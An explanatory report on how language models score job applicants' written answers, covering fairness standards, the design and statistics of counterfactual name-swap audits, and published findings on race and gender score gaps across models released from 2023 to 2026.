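# Bias in how language models score job applicants' written answers and cultural markers

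## How language models score applicants, and what counts as bias

Employers that receive hundreds or thousands of applications for one vacancy often use software to sort them. Some of that software now contains a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large body of text and can write or assess text. The model takes a job description and an applicant's answer to a question and returns a numerical score, which can determine whether anyone at the company reads the answer.

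Applicants' written answers give evidence of skill, but they also show, often unintentionally, which languages the applicants speak, where they went to school, how they worship or what they do at weekends. Deleting an applicant's name doesn't remove these details. If they affect the score, applicants from some groups may lose interviews for reasons unrelated to the job.

### From answer to score

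Suppose a company is hiring customer-support advisers and asks every applicant to describe a time they calmed an upset person. One applicant writes about volunteering in the kitchen of a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship. A visitor who had waited too long for a meal lost his temper, and she calmed him by talking to him, partly in Punjabi.

A recruiter sets up the vacancy before any applicant answers. For its *Technical Annex* (2026), the campaign group Privacy International did this in two commercial tools, Manatal and Talenteria, which both had a text box for the job description and further fields for the recruiter's own criteria. How commercial products then process the answers is usually hidden, so research systems give the clearest view. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recorded job seekers answering five interview questions on video, converted the speech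 to text, and replaced names and cities with placeholders such as "Person X". Their prompt, the text that a language model receives as input, told the model to act as a recruiter and not to speculate about the applicant's background. It also defined four qualities: hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling. The model rated between one and four items under each quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average of those ratings became the score for that quality. An applicant rated 4, 5 and 3 on the three hireability items would get a hireability score of 4.0.

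A set of definitions and scales like this is called a rubric. *OASIS* (2026), a research platform, turns an evaluator's rubric into a prompt, records which version of the rubric produced each score, and lets the evaluator overrule the result. Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) built a prototype, described in *Beyond the Resumé*, in which the model also conducts the interview and revises its estimate of each quality in the rubric as the applicant replies. They tested it only on simulated applicants.

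Hiring software then compares the score with a cut-off or uses it to rank applicants. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports a trial in which the group set Talenteria's cut-off at 6 out of 10, so the software should have moved every lower-scoring applicant to a "Reject" folder. It moved two copies of a CV that scored 2.83, but not other copies with the same score. When the group repeatedly submitted the same scripted interview answers for a legal post, the scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0, so an applicant near the cut-off could pass or fail by chance alone.

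Talenteria (2026) replied to Privacy International that some variation is expected, since qualified people also weigh the same CV differently, and that job-based criteria and recruiter review reduce the practical effect of this variation. The company also said it has since moved to a newer OpenAI model and now lets recruiters override the CV match score.

Review by a recruiter can mean very little. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a manager who saw each candidate's answers beside a red, amber or green score. The manager had been trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrated on candidates scored green and glanced at those scored red before rejecting them. If the gurdwara story is scored red in a system like that, the model has in effect made the decision.

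### How widely employers use such scoring

The best documentary evidence comes from the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, for which more than 30 employers voluntarily described their practices between March 2025 and January 2026. According to its *Key findings* chapter, employers used automated tools to score written responses to interview questions and interview transcripts, among other things, and tended to do so before applicants had any direct contact with a person. They mostly used the tools for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate or early-career posts. One company received around 10,000 applications for 100 places.

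The ICO did not record which of these tools contain language models. Privacy International reports that Talenteria's website says its product uses OpenAI's ChatGPT for initial screening and assessments, though the group could not tell whether every score came from ChatGPT. Employers do score written answers by machine, but it is much harder to say how many use language models to do it, because the survey questions cover "AI" in general.

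Those surveys disagree widely. SHRM, the US association for human-resources staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 39% of respondents' organisations used AI somewhere in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. (The report gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another.) Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in human resources. SHRM lists writing job adverts and scheduling interviews among the most common recruiting uses, along with screening résumés, so the share of organisations that use AI to score written answers must be smaller than 27% in this sample.

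Companies that sell services to job seekers report far higher numbers. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* puts the use of AI in hiring decisions at 73% of employers, and Resume Genius found that 87% of hiring managers use AI in at least one part of recruitment. Much of the gap between these figures and SHRM's 27% may come from whom each company asked and how broad the question was. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a survey in which nearly 80% of respondents said their companies used AI in hiring, but only 35% named screening or ranking applications, 23% pre-screening interviews, and 21% creating or scoring tests. Hirevue, which sells interview software and is therefore describing its own market, reports a move to "operational transformation" across the whole hiring process in its *2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026).

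British graduate employers were more cautious. The Institute of Student Employers' *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025) found that AI worked alone in 15% of game-based assessments and 8% of other psychometric tests, while in-person interviews and group exercises were run almost entirely by people. Yet 62% of the employers expected to use AI in recruitment in future. On this evidence, machine scoring of written answers was still a minority practice at the end of 2025, concentrated among employers that receive the most applications. That concentration matters because one such employer can score thousands of people with the same rubric.

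### What the terms mean for one applicant

A **protected characteristic** is a trait that the law forbids employers to base hiring decisions on, such as race, sex, religion, age or disability. The applicant in the example is Sikh and of Punjabi origin, so her religion and ethnic origin are both protected characteristics. She states neither, but she mentions a gurdwara and a language. These are **cultural markers**, features of an application that are more common in some social groups than in others.

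Each of them is also a **proxy**, a feature that is not itself protected but carries information about a protected characteristic. Volunteering in a gurdwara strongly suggests that an applicant is Sikh, whereas speaking Punjabi is weaker evidence because many Muslims and Hindus speak it too. A proxy does harm only when it changes the score.

Suppose a model gives an applicant's answer a 7 when it mentions a community centre's kitchen and a 6 when it mentions a gurdwara's kitchen, with every other word the same. Researchers look for such differences using counterfactual pairs, two versions of one application that differ only in the feature being tested. If the drop is systematic, it is evidence of **disparate treatment**, treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. The European term is direct discrimination.

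Suppose instead that the rubric awards extra points for examples from paid employment. The software applies that rule to everyone, regardless of religion. But if Sikh applicants draw on volunteering more often than others, fewer of them will reach the cut-off. This is **disparate impact**, called indirect discrimination in Europe, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate job-related justification.

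That definition relies on **job relevance**, which is whether a feature of an answer bears on how well the person would do the job. Calming an angry visitor is plainly relevant to customer support. Speaking Punjabi is relevant if the company has Punjabi-speaking customers, and otherwise probably isn't. The name of the building is irrelevant. The company would have to find out whether paid experience is relevant.

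*Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) describes two usual ways to check whether a tool's scores are relevant to a job. An employer can test whether scores correlate with a later measure of performance, such as supervisors' ratings, or compare what the tool scores with what the job requires. The review is favourable to machine scoring and puts the typical correlation with job performance at about 0.20, or 0.40 after statistical correction, similar to that of mental ability tests. That correlation is useful to an employer filling many posts, but performance leaves most of the variation in scores unexplained, so features unrelated to the work could still affect them.

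Privacy International found a small case of irrelevant scoring in a Talenteria feature. The group set a question about programming languages whose expected answer included Java and C#. Applicants who listed Rust, C++, Python and others got one star out of four and the verdict "No match". A technical recruiter might well have judged that someone fluent in C++ could pick up Java. Talenteria replied that the feature is for strict requirements such as licences and work permits.

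### Why a gap in scores is not yet bias

A **score gap** is the difference in average score between two groups or two versions of an application, whatever its cause. Rao and colleagues found that transcripts from 100 Indian job seekers scored lower than transcripts from 100 people recruited in the UK and Ireland, even after anonymisation. Prejudice in the model could produce this gap, but so could differences between the samples. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 from one university, who reported professional fluency in English. The other participants all spoke English as a first language, half were 30 or older, and 36 were not students. Several of the possible questions were about work experience and leadership, and a 40-year-old usually has more to say about these than a young student. The gap is a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to tell whether the model's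 preferences or differences in what people said caused the lower scores.

Equal averages don't show whether a model is biased either. Suppose four applicants from group A each score 7, and four from group B score 9, 9, 5 and 5. Both groups average 7, but with a cut-off of 6, all of group A goes through and only half of group B does. A penalty can also make the averages equal. If group B's answers deserve an average of 8 and group A's deserve 7, a model that takes a point off each of group B's answers for their dialect will give both groups an average of 7.

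### Three standards of fairness

Three standards are in common use for judging whether a score is fair. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, define them formally in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*.

*Equal treatment of matched individuals* means that two applicants who are alike in every job-relevant respect get the same result. Under the strict form, counterfactual fairness, the decision must stay the same if the applicant's protected characteristic were different and everything it does not influence stayed fixed. Swapping a name is not enough to test this, because if someone's upbringing shaped how they tell a story, the storytelling would have to change too.

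*Equal selection rates*, also called demographic parity, concerns only outcomes and requires that the same share of each group be selected. The usual measure is the **selection-rate ratio**, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 60 of 100 applicants from group A are selected and 45 of 100 from group B, the ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Under the **four-fifths rule**, from US federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.80, such as this one, is a warning sign of disparate impact.

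The rule is simple, but crude when groups are small or nearly everyone passes. With ten applicants in each group, 6 passes against 5 gives 0.83 and 6 against 4 gives 0.67, so one applicant can change the result. When pass rates are high, the ratio can hide a large gap in failure rates. Pass rates of 95% and 80% give 0.84, although the second group fails four times as often. Suppliers also use the rule outside the United States. Cloisters' *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit outcomes report*, by a London barristers' chambers, notes that the ICO found it in many suppliers' bias tests, and treats this as a sign that some of them do not understand discrimination law.

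*Equal accuracy for equally able people* takes ability into account. Equal opportunity requires that the same share of able applicants pass in each group. Equalized odds also requires that the same share of unable applicants pass in each group.

These standards can pull against one another. Say that 60 of the 100 applicants in group A could do the job well, and 45 of the 100 in group B. The company can choose between three policies:

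| Policy | Selection-rate ratio | Able applicants who pass (A / B) | Unable applicants who pass (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everyone who is able and nobody else | 0.75 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Pass 60 from each group | 1.00 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 27% |
| Pass 45 from each group | 1.00 | 75% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

A scorer that makes no mistakes fails the four-fifths rule here. Equalising the selection rates would mean either passing 15 people from group B who cannot do the job or rejecting 15 people from group A who can. Either way, equally able applicants would get different results depending on their group.

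A model can also pass a name-swap test of equal treatment and still be less accurate for one group. Suppose two groups each have 40 able applicants, and the model passes only answers that follow a set order from situation to task to action to result. If 36 of the able applicants in group A and 24 in group B write that way, the model passes 90% of the able applicants in group A and 60% in group B, even though changing the name on an answer would never change whether it passes.

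Yashwant and colleagues used 100 artificial candidates to test a system that ranks CVs by their similarity to the job description. When they changed the candidates' identity, scores and shortlists stayed within the chosen tolerances, but a measure of how far candidates moved up or down the ranking gave borderline results. They argue for reporting several measures together, which seems right, though the employer still has to decide which one matters most.

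An employer also has only part of the data it needs to apply the third standard. In the earlier example, 60 people in group A and 45 in group B passed. If 60 people in each group were able, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the scorer would have missed a quarter of the able people in group B. To tell this scorer from the flawless one, the employer would have to know how the rejected applicants would have performed, and it has performance records only for the people it hired.

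## How counterfactual tests are built and read

A counterfactual pair can show whether changing one feature changed one score. In a **counterfactual test**, researchers compare scores across many such pairs and attribute systematic differences to the changed feature. Social scientists, who call this method a correspondence experiment, used it on human employers long before they used it on language models. Researchers in Britain were running such experiments by 1970.

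### Experiments on human employers

A gap between groups in real hiring records, like a gap in scores, may reflect differences between applicants that researchers cannot see. Some researchers have instead sent matched pairs of trained actors to interviews, but two actors never match exactly, and they know what the study is about. Fictitious résumés avoid both problems because the researcher can send the same document under either name.

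Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. For most ads they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés, and in each pair they randomly gave one a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and tested them on people in public places in Chicago, dropping names such as Maurice and Jerome that many people did not associate with Black men.

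Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. At those rates, an applicant with a White-sounding name would need to answer about 10 advertisements to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black-sounding name about 15. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with Black-sounding names.

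For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,600 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Most jobs received eight applications, in pairs with one distinctively Black and one distinctively White name. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for other details the researchers varied, such as age and sex. Because they applied to as many as 125 jobs at each company, they could also compare companies. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, so the average gap is a poor estimate of the gap at any one company.

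### Building a test for a language model

A language model can take the employer's place in the same design. The tester starts with real or artificial base applications. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) followed Kline and colleagues' procedure to build artificial profiles for about 6,000 real job postings. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 applicants for teaching posts in a Texas school district. Artificial profiles are easier to control, but real applications are closer to what a hiring system processes.

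The tester then changes one feature. In a short profile this can mean replacing just the name, but in Gaebler and colleagues' documents the name was one of several clues to race and sex. They therefore also changed pronouns and titles, replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, and masked references to spouses, parenthood and ethnic background that might contradict the new identity. They produced eight versions of each real application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes.

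A word-by-word comparison of the versions should show only the intended changes. The tester must also check that the model links the new name to the intended group, since a model that doesn't make this link will pass the test even if it is biased. Gaebler and colleagues asked each model to state the applicant's race and sex, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. The exceptions came mainly from less powerful models that refused or gave unusable answers.

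If the model receives both applications at once, the tester should randomise which comes first. If it receives them separately, the tester should not send all the White-named versions on Monday and all the Black-named ones on Tuesday, because a supplier can update a model overnight without telling anyone. The tester then runs each version several times and repeats the test with reworded instructions. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompt by having a model translate it into another language and back, and the estimated effects of race and sex changed only modestly.

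Testing a cultural marker also requires a comparison with a similar activity that lacks the marker. Kline and colleagues listed an LGBTQ school club on some of their résumés. Belonging to any club might help or harm an applicant, so they listed political or academic clubs on others. Similarly, the right comparison for volunteering in a gurdwara's kitchen is volunteering in a church's or community centre's kitchen, because an application with no volunteering would differ in experience as well as in religion.

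### Rewriting an answer in another style

A tester can swap a name or a club without changing the rest of the text. Style affects every sentence, so testing it means rewriting the whole answer while keeping its content. One version of the gurdwara story might read: "I asked him to sit down, found out he had waited forty minutes, and brought him a meal." A more conversational version might read: "We had a chat and it turned out he'd been waiting ages, so he got his food and was fine after that."

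The rewrite removed content as well as formality. The forty minutes became "ages", "I" became "we", and it is no longer clear who brought the meal. A model that scored this version lower might be responding to weaker evidence of skill rather than the style.

To guard against this, the tester can list the facts in the original, such as who did what and with what result, and check that each appears in the rewrite. People who don't know the purpose of the test can then judge whether both versions show the same skill. A quicker check uses software to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measures how close the two lists are. But two answers can be close on that measure even if one omits the detail that earned the marks. A second language model can also be asked whether the versions mean the same thing, but it may share the scoring model's biases about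 style. If the job involves writing to customers, clarity is itself relevant, so no tester can make an answer less clear without changing something that matters for the job.

An automated check can also be circular. In their 2026 proposal for testing applicant tracking systems, the software that stores and ranks applications, Yashwant and colleagues have a language model write both résumés in each pair. It first writes résumés with no sign of identity, some of them deliberately unsuited to the job so that the test can also catch unqualified applicants whom the system ranks higher because of their identity. The model then adds details of sex, age, distance from work, languages or disability, under instructions to leave the qualifications alone. To check that it did, they compare how well the two résumés match the job description, using the same score whose fairness they are testing. If the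 variant scores lower, they cannot tell whether the model weakened the qualifications or the ranking system penalised the identity.

Their worked example, offered as an illustration rather than evidence about a real product, produced 90 results: 86 passes, 4 marked for investigation and no failures. The passes are less reassuring than they look because each of the nine variants changes several traits at once. The variant that moved candidates furthest up or down the ranking presented them as older women with a disability, so nobody can tell which of these traits was responsible.

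The system also ranked the candidates in each variant only against one another. If it deducted the same amount from every older disabled woman, their order would not change, and none of the 80 rank-based results would show the penalty. A comparison of average scores would show it, but the average rose slightly in all nine variants, whatever traits the text mentioned, so the extra text itself may have been the cause. A control variant with a neutral addition would help to settle this. The proposal includes a useful precaution for systems that use a language model to score candidates. A model from a different family writes the résumés, because a model may give higher scores to text in its own style.

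### From decisions to a gap

Once the model has decided on every version, the simplest result is the selection gap, which is one group's selection rate minus the other's. Gao and colleagues' audit of 14 models provides a worked example. They asked each model whether to advance a candidate to a phone interview, and changed only the name. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, gave these results:

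| Decisions on the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Yes to the White-coded name only | 953 |
| Yes to the Black-coded name only | 443 |
| Same decision on both | 22,628 |
| Total | 24,024 |

The 22,628 pairs with matching decisions affect both selection rates equally. Only the **discordant pairs**, those whose two versions receive different decisions, contribute to the gap. With b for the pairs that favour the White-coded name, c for those that favour the Black-coded name and n for all pairs:

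selection gap = (b − c) / n = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

This gap is almost the same as the one Kline and colleagues measured among human employers. Gao and colleagues call their model's gap larger, but they compare it with 1.6 points, whereas Kline and colleagues report 2.1 in their article.

Chance alone could produce some gap. **McNemar's test** checks for this by treating each discordant pair as the toss of a coin. If the name had no effect, the 1,396 discordant pairs should split about evenly, with 698 on each side. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

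χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is extremely unlikely to explain a value of 186.

The statistic grows with the amount of data, so a large statistic does not necessarily mean a large gap. With a tenth of the data, say 95 pairs going one way and 44 the other out of 2,402, the gap would still be 2.12 points but the statistic would be about 18. When a model gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the tester subtracts one version's score from the other's within each pair, averages the differences, and tests whether that average is further from zero than chance would explain.

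### Clusters, multiple comparisons and noise

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but Gao and colleagues used each job posting for four pairs. If something in a posting makes the model sensitive to names, all four pairs may show a gap in the same direction, and treating them as independent would overstate the certainty of the result. The researchers therefore kept each posting's pairs together as a cluster and recalculated the gap on 6,006 postings drawn at random from the original 6,006, allowing repeats. They did this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. A calculation that ignores the clusters gives nearly the same range, so clustering had little effect here.

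Having few base texts can greatly limit the evidence from a counterfactual test, even when the test includes many pairs. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether models assess pain differently according to a patient's race and sex. Their first study had up to 60 pairs for each comparison, but all of them came from six medical cases. Six cases can lean up or down in only 2⁶ = 64 ways. Even the most lopsided result, with all six leaning the same way, would occur by chance 2 times in 64, or about 3% of the time. Rerunning the models cannot make the evidence stronger than that. A hiring test with ten original answers and a thousand rewrites of each has the same limitation, because it still covers only ten answers.

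Testing many models or groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. At the usual 5% threshold, tests of 14 unbiased models would produce at least one false alarm about half the time (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51). The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 14 = 0.0036. Two of the race gaps that Gao and colleagues had found significant did not meet this stricter threshold.

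The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the results that count as significant. Young and Matthews applied it to 1,386 comparisons. Twenty-five were significant before the correction, and none were afterward. When they corrected within smaller sets of comparisons instead, six remained significant, all showing higher pain ratings or more opioid treatment for Black patients.

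A language model's answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same, and the amount of variation between repeated runs is called the **noise floor**. Young and Matthews measured it by running identical prompts with different seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random choices. When the prompt stated the patient's race and sex, Google's Gemma 3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9% of these pairs of runs. When the patient's identity changed as well as the seed, the decision differed in 19.3% of pairs. Reporting only the 19.3% would make the model look highly sensitive to identity, although nearly all of that variation also occurs when only the seed changes.

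Using the same seed for both versions cut the figure to 5.7%. However, some services don't accept seeds, and using the same one brought no benefit in 11 of the 22 model set-ups that used them. Gao and colleagues instead set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and treated each decision as fixed. Some variation may remain even then. Young and Matthews cite work by Atil and colleagues, who found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of models set to give the same answer every time.

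Noise makes a real gap harder to detect, but it does not usually create one, because random changes should favour each group about equally often. If noise added 500 discordant pairs in each direction to the GPT-3.5-turbo results, the gap would stay at 2.12 points, but McNemar's statistic would fall from 186 to 108. In a smaller test, noise on that scale could make the gap undetectable.

When a test finds no difference, its report should therefore state the smallest difference the test could reliably have detected. Young and Matthews calculate this as 2.80 × s / √n, where s is the standard deviation (spread) of the paired differences and n is the number of pairs. A test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. If the paired differences in a hiring test had a standard deviation of 1 point, a test with 100 independent pairs could reliably detect an average difference of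 0.28 points but would usually miss one of 0.1. Young and Matthews' first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so it is weak evidence that the models treated those patients equally.

### What a changed word stands for

These calculations can show that a changed word affected a decision, but they cannot establish counterfactual fairness, the strict form of equal treatment. Matt Kusner and colleagues, whose 2017 definition Yashwant and colleagues cite, define it with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one factor to another means the first influences the second. In the gurdwara example, arrows might run from the applicant's religion to where she volunteers and how she learned to tell stories, and from those to the text the model scores. No arrow would run from her religion to how calm she is under pressure.

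Write A for the protected characteristic, X for the other things known about the applicant, and U for background factors that A does not influence. A score Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for an applicant with A = a and X = x, for every possible score y and every alternative value a′:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

The notation A←a′ means setting the characteristic A to a′ and letting the change pass along every arrow leading from it. To calculate the right-hand side, a researcher estimates U from what is known about the applicant, sets A to a′, and works out what X and the score would have been.

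This can give the opposite result from a name swap. Suppose people in group B learn to tell stories in a way that lowers their score for structure by one point. An applicant from group B whose skill deserves a 7 writes an answer that the model scores 6. Changing the name doesn't change the rest of the text, so the score stays at 6 and the model passes the name test. But if the same person had been in group A, they would have written an answer that scored 7, so the model is not counterfactually fair. A model that added a point for members of group B would be counterfactually fair in this example but would fail the name test, because switching to a group A name would remove the extra point.

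Yashwant and colleagues write that the definition "maps almost directly" onto paired résumés, which seems too strong given this example. The definition also depends on the right graph. Nobody can observe the one-point effect of upbringing directly, and a researcher who left it out of the graph would judge the first model fair.

Critics object more fundamentally that nobody can change a person's race or culture and leave the rest of the person the same. Being Black in the United States, or growing up in a Sikh family in Britain, can affect where people live, which schools they attend and how others treat them. If a researcher holds all of this fixed, it is unclear what is left to change, but if it all changes too, the comparison is with a different person who would have written a different application. On this view, replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" changes a label, and calling the result the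 effect of race is a mistake.

Researchers usually respond to this objection by narrowing their claims. Bertrand and Mullainathan say that, strictly speaking, their results concern the "racial soundingness" of names, and Kline and colleagues describe their experiment as manipulating employers' perceptions. Employers respond to what a résumé suggests about the applicant, and an experiment can change what it suggests. Kline and colleagues add that an employer whose decision depends on an applicant's perceived race has engaged in disparate treatment under US law.

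I find no fault in this reply when a test detects a gap, but it also limits what a passed test can show.

 

Gaebler and colleagues note that a system that deletes names before scoring would automatically pass a name test, yet could still infer applicants' race or sex from the remaining text and penalise them for it. Signals other than names may also have different effects. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts by Tonneau and colleagues, in which different cues for the same group changed models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped.

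Names can also signal class. In the five surveys behind *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Americans tended to think that people with typically Black and Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class. A gap between the scores for Emily and Lakisha could therefore reflect a response to both race and class.

Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to check whether the names in their study also signaled class. About 92% of girls with the White names had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61% of girls with the Black names. Within each racial group, however, résumés with names linked to better-educated mothers did not get significantly more callbacks, and a better address did not narrow the racial gap. Kline and colleagues likewise found no significant differences between first names within the same race and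 sex. Class is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but these checks cannot rule out that employers attach the same class stereotype to all the Black names.

Choosing different names only partly solves the problem. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that names more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers, such as Jalen and Nia, are less likely to strike people as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. A tester who picks names to weaken the class signal may therefore weaken the racial signal too.

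Using several names for each group makes it possible to see when one name is driving the result. Gaebler and colleagues used twenty for each combination of race and sex. Young and Matthews used only two in their first study, but that was enough to explain one apparent pattern. With names as the only cue, Gemma 3 rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names. The other groups averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh.

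## What happens when only the name changes

In field experiments by Bertrand and Mullainathan and by Kline and colleagues, human employers called back applicants with White-sounding names more often than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names. Language models learn from human writing, so they could easily have picked up the same bias, and some early name experiments found it. Most later experiments found either no gap or a small gap in favour of women and Black applicants.

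### Experiments on models from 2023 and 2024

The strongest evidence of bias against Black applicants comes from models that rank résumés without writing any assessment of them. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models built on Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023. Each model ranks résumés by how close their embeddings are to the job description's. The researchers used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and put one of 120 first names at the top of each résumé. The surname was always Williams, which nearly equal numbers of Black and White Americans have.

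They then checked which group's résumés appeared more often among the closest matches. Résumés with White names did so in 85.1% of tests, and those with women's names in only 11.1%. Black men's résumés did worst, and in some comparisons the other group's appeared more often in every test. These percentages measure how often the gap was statistically significant, not how large it was.

The results also depended on details unrelated to race. When Wilson and Caliskan shortened the résumés, so that the name made up more of the text, the number of biased outcomes rose by 22.2%. Some names are much more common in written text than others, and when the researchers changed how they matched names for frequency, the advantage in most tests could switch from White names to Black ones. The models may therefore have been responding partly to how common a name was.

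Results were more mixed for chat models, which can be told to act as a recruiter. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomized each résumé's name, work history, education and skills instead of using counterfactual pairs. With this many résumés, the groups' average qualifications should be almost the same.

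On average, White women scored 0.22 points higher than White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, and Black men scored 0.30 points lower. The average for all Black applicants was only 0.07 points below the average for White applicants, so comparing applicants by race alone would have hidden most of these differences.

Even gaps this small on a 100-point scale can affect who passes, because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, and five points can decide the outcome for someone near the cut-off. An average penalty of 0.30 points would result if about 6 in every 100 Black men scored five points lower and the rest lost nothing. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than White men, and Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than White men. If exactly 35% of White men passed, the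 selection-rate ratio between Black men and Black women would be 33.6 / 36.7 = 0.92, so the four-fifths rule would not flag the difference.

In the version they published in 2025, An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and found differences of about 1 to 3 percentage points in the chance of being hired. According to the researchers' VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models gave women higher scores. The summary is inconsistent about Black men, attributing the penalty first to "most models" and later to all five. In *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024), seven of ten models were also significantly biased against men in at least one industry.

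Gaebler and colleagues gave their models much more to read, because they used real applications for teaching jobs that included interview transcripts. Each model summarised the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, rated professionalism, experience and fit, and then rated the applicant overall from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). The published study covers 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. On average, the models rated women slightly higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly higher than White ones. Gaebler and colleagues calculate that these gaps would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the highest cut-offs.

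The school district is racially diverse, which might have led the model to favor minority teachers as a good match for its pupils. To test this, the researchers replaced the district's name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia and ran GPT-3.5 again. The pattern stayed much the same. It also persisted when they removed the interview transcripts and when they told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance.

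### Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

These experiments used different jobs, names and scoring scales, so they can't show whether models changed over time. Gao and colleagues, whose GPT-3.5-turbo results were the earlier worked example, gave all 14 of their models the same task. The models were released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model read a short profile and could answer only "yes" or "no". Besides the 24,024 pairs for race, the study also used 48,048 pairs for gender, each with a man and a woman whose names suggested the same race.

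In the table, a positive gap favours White-coded names or men, and a negative gap favours Black-coded names or women. Gaps are in percentage points, and "n.s." means the 95% interval includes zero.

| Model | Released | "Yes" rate, race test | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
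| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | no data |
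| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year before Anthropic released it.)

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that clearly favoured White-coded names, and the only one that clearly favoured men. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black-coded names, and ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap in either test.

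Most of the gaps in the table are small, and Claude 3 Haiku's is by far the largest. It advanced about 28% of women and 22% of men, a selection-rate ratio of about 0.79, which is just below the four-fifths threshold.

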